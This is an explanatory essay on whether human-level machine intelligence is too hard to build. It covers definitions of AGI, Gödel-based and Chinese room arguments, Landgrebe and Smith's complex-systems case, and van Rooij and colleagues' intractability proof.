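# Could human-level machine intelligence or intelligence augmentation prove too difficult to develop?

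## What it would mean for human-level intelligence to be too hard to build

Human-level machine intelligence, now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the ability of a machine to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasts of such machines, and of people made far more intelligent than anyone now alive, usually assume that researchers will solve the technical problems. Sceptics reply that researchers may never solve them, or that the solutions may cost more than anyone can afford. Whether the sceptics are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "too hard" and what counts as human level.

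No machine is yet an undisputed example of human-level intelligence, but a hypothetical one is a single system that a firm could put into any desk job. It would learn the firm's accounts in its first week and later train a new colleague or work out why a customer had stopped ordering. A narrow system performs well on one kind of task but cannot carry that ability over to others. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and does nothing else. Musser treats level and generality as separate dimensions, so a calculator that became a thousand times faster would be just as narrow.

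Intelligence augmentation, the other goal, means raising people's intellectual abilities by changing the brain or by joining people to machines. A drug that improved memory would count, and so would an ordinary computer. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. Augmentation starts from a working brain, whereas the builders of a machine have to produce all of intelligence themselves, so one goal could prove too hard even if the other did not.

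### Good's forecast and Vinge's doubt

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first well-known forecast in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but that the designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

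The predicted machine had not been built when the twentieth century ended. Vinge had already put the date later, writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might do so together with their users. Links between person and computer might grow so close that the user would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The first route is machine intelligence, the last two are augmentation, and the second is somewhere in between.

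Vinge then conceded that "maybe it won't happen at all". He mentioned the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against machine minds, and then a more practical worry about hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of participants thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain in computing power. Most expected parity in ten to forty years. But another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

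If computing power doubled every two years, a gap of three orders of magnitude would close in about 20 years and a gap of ten in about 66. Even the larger gap would prevent human-level intelligence only if growth stopped before the gap closed. Vinge described how growth might level off if engineers proved unable to automate the design work that further hardware improvements required. That obstacle has at least partly gone. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman described how OpenAI used its own model to optimise the design of a new chip. With a month to go before a deadline, the engineers let the model keep finding improvements and put off reading what it had done until afterwards.

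Neither Good nor Vinge used the term AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of that paper. AGI is also a lower target than the machines Good and Vinge were writing about, which would be more intelligent than any human. If human-level intelligence is too hard to build, then those machines are too.

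### Four claims of different strength

A person who says human-level machines are too hard to build may be making any of four claims, and evidence that refutes one may not bear on another.

The boldest claim is that the goal is impossible in principle: no computer could do what a human mind does, however large it was and however long it ran. Budgets and dates have no bearing on this claim. Any good reason to think that the brain is a physical system whose relevant workings a computer could reproduce counts against it, and so does a machine that does the job. But a machine that succeeds at a task shows only that a machine can perform it, not that the machine understands what it is doing. Someone could therefore still hold that machines lack understanding even if they did all of people's intellectual work.

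A subtler claim is that building a human-level mind is intractable in the computer science sense, meaning that it is possible in principle, but not by any method whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Suppose a problem has 100 parts. A method that needs the cube of that number takes a million steps. One that needs 2 multiplied by itself 100 times takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would keep a computer running at a billion billion steps a second busy for some 40,000 years. Each added part doubles the work, so a computer twice as fast could handle only one more part in the same time. If the claim were true, more money would hardly help. Finding a fast method would count against the claim. So would showing that the problem proved intractable is harder than the one engineers face, for example because it requires success in every possible case, while people succeed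 only in the usual ones.

Another claim is that the goal is possible but requires more resources than will be available. This claim compares the resources required with those anyone will have, so the difficulty has a definite size, as in Vinge's ten orders of magnitude. Evidence against it could be a method that requires fewer resources or growth in the resources available. Available resources have certainly grown. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. But this growth is little evidence of how much the goal requires, and an argument that leaves that amount unstated is hard to test. "Prohibitively difficult" usually describes a goal that the laws of nature allow but that requires more time, money, computing power or insight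 than anyone will be able to apply. The phrase covers intractability as well as a shortage of resources.

The weakest claim is that progress will be slower than enthusiasts expect. It concedes that the goal is reachable, and it can be tested by comparing forecasts with what happens. Good's forecast was too optimistic. Other forecasts may have been too pessimistic. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. The researchers' combined forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. About three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026),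 an unreleased model generated the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it.

The common mistake is to treat evidence for the weakest claim as evidence for a stronger one. Sixty years of missed dates are a good reason to distrust predictions of when human-level intelligence will be built, but a poor reason to believe it is impossible, because a possible but difficult project would also have produced missed dates. The opposite mistake is to treat rapid progress on some tasks as proof that no obstacle remains on the others.

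### One method or every method

Showing that human-level machine intelligence is too hard to build would require showing that every method fails, not just one. In a spring 2026 interview with Big Technology, Brockman said OpenAI had "definitively answered" the debate about how far text models could go, and that they would go all the way to AGI. If he is right, human-level machine intelligence can be built, since one working method is enough. If he is wrong, the question remains as open as before, because another method might still work.

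Brockman told Stratechery about an older episode that shows how one method can fail even though the goal is achievable. In 1950 Alan Turing argued that nobody could write down all the rules for answering questions as a person would, and proposed a "child machine" that would learn from rewards and punishments instead. Decades later, when Brockman was a student at Harvard, professors showed him the best language software of the time. It still relied on hand-coded rules and diagrams of sentence grammar, and he concluded that it would never scale to AGI. He was right about hand-coded rules, but systems that learned from text later held open-ended conversations, so it would have been wrong to conclude that no machine ever would.

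The same mistake is easy to make with current systems. Aguilera Briones (2026) reports in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper that applied human psychological test batteries to AI models, found them critically weak at storing long-term memories. To infer from this that human-level machines are out of reach, one must also assume that no addition to a language model, and no replacement for one, will ever supply the missing memory. The test results contain no evidence for that assumption. Part of the gap has already narrowed by a route few people expected. Brockman said that two years earlier OpenAI would have thought a model needed to hold very long texts in view at once, and that letting it write notes to itself had gone "unreasonably far". Critics can fairly object that taking notes is not the same as learning, which is a reason to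 look at what the notes enable a system to do. Burnell and colleagues take this approach in their framework, which judges systems by what they accomplish, regardless of how.

Some of the sharpest critics of language models still accept the goal of human-level AI. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, says that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet; it would be more compact than a person and would have read far less. His criticism assumes that a better method exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a dispute among experts over whether current approaches can reach AGI at all. Even if they cannot, other approaches might. To rule out every method, a sceptic needs an argument that also covers methods nobody has invented yet, such as a theorem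 about the problem itself or a reason to expect that research will stop making progress.

### How the definition changes the answer

On 3 September 2026, at a press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

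Neither man named a test that Astra had passed. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Brockman relied on OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans" and Huang offered no definition. The same article reports that Nvidia had supplied the chips for Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang had already made one such announcement that year, based on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). A commercial interest does not make a claim false, but nobody can check a claim that comes without a test. Brockman partly conceded this when he told Stratechery that AGI was "almost this blurry thing" and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

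OpenAI has used two different thresholds. Its charter refers to autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it has also referred to systems that are generally smarter than humans. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, questioned the second threshold in comments to the Australian magazine Information Age: "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

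Different answers to Johnson's questions produce different verdicts on the same machine. Aguilera Briones checked one claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim held only under definitions that measured performance on tasks. It failed under those that required a rounded psychological profile or efficiency in learning new skills, and on a scale of levels that Google DeepMind had proposed. Under definitions based on economic value, the result was undetermined because the evidence did not show whether machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The evidence was from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts do not cover Astra, although the disagreement between the definitions does not depend on which model one assesses.

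The meaning of "human-level" depends as much on which people a machine must match as on which abilities are measured. Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition, and propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each faculty, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. Both could be called "human-level", though they differ roughly as much as an ordinary colleague differs from someone outstanding at everything. Under either standard, a system fails if it falls below the threshold on even one faculty, however strong it is on the others.

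Even small changes in wording change the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The two goals are nearly the same, yet the combined forecasts gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The form of the question also mattered when the definition was held fixed. People asked to name a year for a given probability put the even-odds date for tasks 17 years away, while people asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. These forecasts are now dated, but they still show why a forecast for one definition shouldn't be treated as a forecast for another. Wording doesn't explain the whole dispute, since Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, looking at the same data, still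 reach very different conclusions when the definition is settled.

If the standard for human-level intelligence is low enough, machines already meet it and the sceptic is wrong. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The sceptic could remain right for much longer under a high enough standard, such as beating every worker at every task and on price. Matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks lies between the two. It demands breadth, but it leaves out manual work and does not require the machine to be cheaper than a person. It also allows some failures. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old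 can do and Astra cannot. One such failure would disqualify a machine that had to match people at every task, but when the standard is nearly all tasks, the failures would have to add up to a whole kind of thinking that people have and the machine lacks.

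## Arguments that no computer could match human intelligence

Logicians have proved that no machine can perform certain tasks, and some sceptics use such results to argue that human-level machine intelligence is impossible in principle. The best-known argument of this kind relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system has a fixed set of starting assumptions, or axioms, and fixed rules for deriving other statements from them. The system is consistent if the rules never lead to both a statement and its denial. Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves at least one true statement of arithmetic unproved.

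Gödel's proof constructs a statement that in effect means "This statement cannot be proved in this system". If the system could prove the statement, it could also prove that such a proof exists, which contradicts the statement. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the statement, which makes the statement true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines. Every machine corresponds to a formal system, he argues, because it has a finite number of parts and so a finite number of types of operation, which someone with enough paper could write down as axioms and rules. By Gödel's theorem, if the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a true statement it can never produce as true. Lucas adds that a human being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true. He concludes that for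 any machine, there is something a mind can do that the machine cannot.

Adding the unprovable statement to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the result is a different machine with its own unprovable statement. Alan Turing had already objected that beating one machine on one question was a petty triumph, given how often people get things wrong. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, and that a single guaranteed difference is enough to show they are not.

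The doubtful premise is that a mathematician can see that Gödel's statement is true. The statement is true only if the system is consistent, so the mathematician must know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and if a mathematician's reasoning is itself such a system, the same limit applies. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes rather than policies. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people who notice a contradiction give up one side of it.

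That fairly describes how careful people behave, but it doesn't show that they have found every contradiction. Lucas mentioned naive set theory, which seemed like common sense and turned out to be inconsistent. He later pointed out that mathematicians can prove arithmetic consistent using methods from outside arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that those methods must be consistent too, and that it is unclear how people could check their own reasoning from outside it.

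Raatikainen (2020), in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, points out that Lucas needs even a perfectly consistent mathematician to recognise the consistency of any consistent system. Anyone who could do that could immediately settle a huge class of mathematical problems, including Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is false, simple arithmetic can prove it false with a counterexample, so arithmetic plus the conjecture is inconsistent. If it is true, the combination is consistent. A person who could always tell which systems are consistent would therefore have known the answer, yet mathematicians failed to settle the conjecture for centuries. In practice, hardly anyone doubts that elementary arithmetic is consistent, but for some very strong versions of set theory the main evidence of consistency is that nobody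 has yet derived a contradiction.

Lucas's reasoning refutes anyone who names a particular formal system and claims to know with mathematical certainty both that it is consistent and that it matches the human mind. Raatikainen grants this but calls it a minor victory, since a more modest opponent can hold that some formal system matches the mind without knowing which one. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf made the related point that the system might be so complicated that nobody could write out its Gödel statement.

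Penrose revived the argument in two books published in 1989 and 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* reproduces a summary of his version. Suppose a formal system F captures all of my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to falsehood. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel statement of F′ is true, although F′ cannot prove it. But F′ was supposed to include everything I could work out on the assumption that I am F, so I cannot be F. This version no longer assumes that people can judge every possible system, but it still assumes that they know their own reasoning is sound, and the history of naive set theory is a reason to doubt that they do. Penrose also drew conclusions about physics, including that consciousness must arise from quantum processes.

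Even if the argument works, it would still be a weak objection to human-level machine intelligence, since that standard allows a few failures. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo people in almost every respect, so even AI proofs of open mathematical problems do not contradict him. He called the question on which machines fail "niggling" and even "trivial". He also allowed that someone might one day build an artefact so complex that it had a mind and answered Gödel's question correctly. He would have refused to call it a machine, but the name does not affect whether it can be built.

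### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 argument concerns understanding rather than ability. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a book that gives a perfect Chinese reply to any Chinese sentence. Someone outside pushes notes under the door, gets fluent answers back, and concludes that there is a Chinese speaker inside, but the person in the room has only matched symbols. Searle concludes that a computer could likewise hold a conversation without understanding any of it.

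Searle's thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so it can't be evidence that a machine would fail to give them, whether or not he is right about understanding. If the room did a firm's accounts as well as an accountant does, Searle would accept the figures and deny only that the room understood them. The post's author complains that Searle proposed no test that could prove him wrong. That complaint has some force against a theory of understanding, but it hardly matters for what machines can do.

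### Landgrebe and Smith's case against modelling the mind

The most developed recent argument does predict a failure of performance. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, set it out in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a review with the same title, called it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. In outline it runs as follows:

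1. A machine with human-level intelligence would need technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build a model of this kind for a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

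If all five premises are true, human-level machine intelligence is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith compare it to a perpetual motion machine.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, to contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour can be captured in explicit equations. A complicated machine can still be a logic system. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the book's seven features of a complex system. For example, the system's parts and boundaries change over time, and a steady supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium. It is also chaotic, so tiny initial differences can become large. The weather and the stock market are standard examples. Scientists can partly model such systems, and Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a computer could emulate the mind only in the way a forecast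 emulates the weather.

Faster hardware doesn't affect this argument, because computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. If nobody can supply an adequate model, the computer has no adequate algorithm to run.

### From ergodicity to training data

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a paper dated 9 October, restate the case around one of the seven features, non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following a single example for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible examples. Rolling one fair die a million times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does rolling a million dice once. For a quantity X that changes over time, the condition is

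lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average of X along one history as the time T grows without limit. The right side, E[X], is the average over all possible histories. If the two differ, or if the left side does not converge, the process is non-ergodic. What an observer sees then depends on where the history began and what happened in it.

Their example is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player flips a fair coin, and their wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if they win or 0.6 if they lose. The average multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins and loses about equally often, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so the typical player loses roughly 5% of their wealth each round.

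Two rounds show how both figures can be right. If four players each start with £100 and each gets a different one of the four possible results, one ends with £225, two with £90 and one with £36. The average is £110.25, although three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about £13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52p. A few extremely lucky players account for the growth in the average.

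To get from here to AI, Landgrebe and Smith turn to how a model learns. Training adjusts a model f to reduce its average error on n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. Users care about the model's error on new cases. The training error reliably predicts this only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up with the same frequency. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution in use will always differ from the one in training. If they are right, a model can do very well in training and in tests with no guarantee that it will do well afterwards.

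Models are not guaranteed to work on unfamiliar material, and they often fail on it. But non-ergodicity does not imply that training data never match deployment. In the gamble, wealth is non-ergodic, yet every round follows the same rule. The same coin and the same two multipliers would apply to a new player, so a program trained on the records of ten thousand earlier players could correctly warn that player to expect losses. Mismatch can also occur without non-ergodicity, for instance when a developer trains a model on photographs taken in summer and customers use it in winter.

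Landgrebe and Smith reasonably caution that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems and that nobody should infer from it that non-ergodic phenomena are regular. But they still need to show that the human world changes so thoroughly that nothing learned from its past is good enough for its future. This does not follow from the definition of ergodicity. Some things about next year's conversations will be new, but most of the grammar and all of the arithmetic will be the same. The mismatch between past and future is a matter of degree, and how much it harms a given system has to be measured.

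### Their replies to two theoretical objections

Defenders of machine intelligence sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. The usual version shows that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, if the layer is large enough. Defenders infer that if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem shows only that suitable settings exist, not whether training on finite data would find them. They also object that it applies to a fixed function on a closed domain, whereas in a non-ergodic world there may be no stable function to approximate.

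The point about finding the settings is correct, so the theorem doesn't prove that human-level AI is achievable. The objection about stability is weaker, because a function can take the preceding conversation as part of its input, as language models already do. A fixed function that takes in a longer history can therefore reproduce much of the change in a person's answers to the same question from one day to the next.

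The other objection comes from physics. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine, an idealised simple computer, can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed the stronger principle that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. He meant a quantum computer, because a classical one could not meet his standard for simulating quantum systems. If this Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is true and the brain is finitely realisable, a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) cites the principle as one reason the book is unconvincing.

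Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture about physics and not a theorem. They also say that simulating a brain would require the equations and exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings they exchange energy with. Nobody has those equations or could measure that state. Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain and would not predict an open environment.

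The last reply sets too high a standard, because people do not have a predictive model of an open environment either. If a simulated brain received sights and sounds and responded to them as the original would, it would be as intelligent as the original, even if it predicted future events badly.

In their reply about equations, Landgrebe and Smith concede that they "do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known". The obstacle, they write, is the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". In the book, however, they attributed the impossibility to mathematics itself and not to shortcomings in data, hardware, software or human brains. Data that nobody can collect are a shortcoming in data. The 2026 paper also states that the human mind is incapable of creating the required mathematics, which would be a shortcoming in human brains. Landgrebe and Smith still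 conclude that no machine will ever reach human-level intelligence, but their reasons now support, at most, the claim that building such a machine is prohibitively difficult.

Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist, had found the same slippage in the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. He distinguishes two meanings of "cannot": that no known mathematical method can model complex systems, and that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith defend the stronger meaning and liken it to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, because one that did would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. Landgrebe and Smith instead survey methods that fall short and cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that no better mathematics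 will come. Rapaport remarks that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have said the same about calculus.

### Whether people face the same obstacle

If nothing that learns from the past can cope with a changing world, then people shouldn't be able to either. Doctors train on past cases, and their brains evolved in environments without hospitals. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to new situations with no preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. Yet they also describe themselves as strict materialists, who hold that the brain is a purely physical system. So on their view, a physical system with a finite past copes with a non-ergodic world. They need to explain why a computer could not do the same, and non-ergodicity can't be the explanation, because the brain faces it too.

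It is also unclear how well people cope. Simon asks whether individuals do cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and notes that flawed computer models are the best tools anyone has for dealing with hurricanes. A machine could use such models too, so it could cope if they are good enough for coping, and if they aren't, people don't cope either. Landgrebe and Smith apply the same double standard to self-driving cars, in a passage Rapaport quotes, when they demand the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which human drivers don't need to hold a licence.

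People have an advantage over many AI models because they keep learning after their training ends. This is a difference in design, and the argument from complex systems does not rule out a program that updates itself as circumstances change.

### Whether an engineer must model the brain

The argument depends heavily on the premise that emulating the human neurocognitive system is the only way to reach human-level intelligence, and reviewers have criticized this premise on several grounds. Rapaport distinguishes copying how a system works from producing the same results in another way, and AI researchers mostly want the results. People's abilities also vary widely, so there is no single human mind to copy, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

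Simon makes a similar distinction with hurricanes. Forecasters cannot predict exactly when and where a storm now at sea will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, if duplicating a particular person were impossible, people might be unable to upload their own minds, but it could still be possible to build another system with human-level intelligence.

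Landgrebe and Smith do have evidence that modelling nervous systems is hard. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer gives the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped all the connections between them, but in 2023 they still could not model the worm's behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to be working, since intoxication or a partial brain disorder is enough to impair it. But both observations are about brains, and a computer might not have to reproduce a brain to match human intelligence. Aircraft designers did not have to reproduce feathers, even though a bird with damaged feathers flies badly.

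Astral Codex Ten's reviewer objects that engineers often build things they do not understand. By itself, this objection misses part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument, which also covers the huge implicit models that training produces and nobody writes by hand. According to a commenter on *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, Landgrebe and Smith hold that the limit comes from the lack of representative training data, whether or not anyone understands the resulting system. If so, their case depends on the inference from non-ergodicity to useless training data, and that inference fails.

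One could still argue that only a complex system can be intelligent, even if it need not be a copy of a brain. Simon doubts that this would exclude computers. A neural network's parameters change continually during training, and two runs can get stuck in different places depending on where they began, which is non-ergodic behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith answer, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, that anything a computer executes becomes a process of a logic system, but classifying computers this way by definition doesn't establish what they can do.

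The October 2026 paper makes a prediction that could prove wrong. Besides arguing that existing benchmarks are unreliable, Landgrebe and Smith say that properly designed tests will show machines unable to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". A token is a word or part of one, so taken literally, the prediction is that a model will fail on text it has never seen. Any user can show that this is false by typing a long sentence that nobody has written before. AI proofs of open problems are stronger evidence against it, since no one had written those proofs down for a model to copy. Landgrebe and Smith may instead mean that machines will fail when a situation is new in some deeper way, but to make that testable they would have to say in advance how new it must be, and they have not done so.

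## The claimed proof that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data

Rapaport found no proof in Landgrebe and Smith's book that modelling the mind is impossible. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and their colleagues offer a proof of a different claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a computer could do it in principle, but argue that producing such a computer by machine learning is intractable, whatever the training method.

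### How computer scientists show that a problem is hard

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows with the input size n like n² or n³, for example, rather than 2ⁿ. For many problems, nobody knows such an algorithm, even though a proposed answer can be checked quickly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a large jigsaw with a misleading pattern, which may take a very long search to put together but is easy to check once finished.

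The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose answers it can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are outside P, but nobody has proved it.

A standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. It gives a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, each condition offering three alternatives, and asks whether some choice of values meets them all. A list with two conditions might be:

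(x or y or z) and (not-x or not-y or z)

Setting x to true and y to false works. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so trying them all soon becomes impractical as n grows.

Computer scientists compare problems using reductions, which are quick ways of translating one problem into another. MIT's lecture notes *Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity* (2024) discuss the standard reduction from 3-SAT to a problem about networks. The list above becomes six points, one for each alternative. Lines connect the three points that belong to the same condition, and any two points that contradict each other, such as x and not-x. The task is then to pick two points with no line between them. The points x and not-y qualify, and they give the solution already found. A list of m conditions produces 3m points, from which one has to pick m with no lines between them.

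A fast method for picking points would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Since 3-SAT is NP-hard, the network problem must be too. To show that a new problem is hard, one has to translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one, not the reverse.

People have used such results to predict the limits of AI since the 1970s. According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Rabin predicted then that these results would inevitably restrict what AI could do, because so many reasoning tasks involve logical deduction.

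### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with something b that a person might do in it. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which covers the possible situations and human responses to them. The data contain no errors or irrelevant material, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her program is trained and tested on the same distribution, so this argument, unlike Landgrebe and Smith's, does not rely on non-ergodicity.

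Ingenia also has a limit K on the size of the program, which represents the available computer memory. Her task is to find a program A, no larger than K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might display in situation s, and n is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The program must exceed this probability by a margin ε(n) that is "non-negligible", meaning that for large n it is at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

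This is a very weak standard. Suppose situations are 100 digits long, there are two possible behaviours, one of which is human-like, and the margin is 1/n². Guessing succeeds 50% of the time, so a program that succeeds 50.01% of the time passes. Ingenia's method only has to produce such a program with a probability δ(n) that is also non-negligible, for example once in 10,000 attempts.

Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately chose a weak standard. They reason that if meeting it is intractable, building a convincing human-like mind from messy real data must be harder.

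### From Perfect-vs-Chance to the Ingenia theorem

The proof starts from an artificial problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, that has no special connection with human thought. The solver receives samples (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit, 0 or 1. The solver also receives a size limit k and a promise that the samples come from one of two sources. In the perfect case, an efficient program no larger than k always predicts y correctly from x. In the chance case, no program of that size is right with a probability above

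1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ)

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With n = 100 and c = 0.9, the excess over one half is only about one in 10¹⁹. The problem is to tell which case applies.

Although the cases could hardly be more different, telling them apart is hard. Van Rooij and colleagues take this from Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, who proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. They then argue by contradiction:

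1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, treating each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour. Set K equal to k.
3. Run M many times, because any single run may fail. Test each resulting program on new samples and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

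M will eventually find a program that beats guessing in the perfect case, where a good one exists, but not in the chance case, where no program of the permitted size can do noticeably better than guessing. If M succeeds once in 10,000 runs, the chance that 100,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 22,000. The numbers of runs and test samples needed grow only as powers of n, so the whole procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time. If that is impossible, M can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

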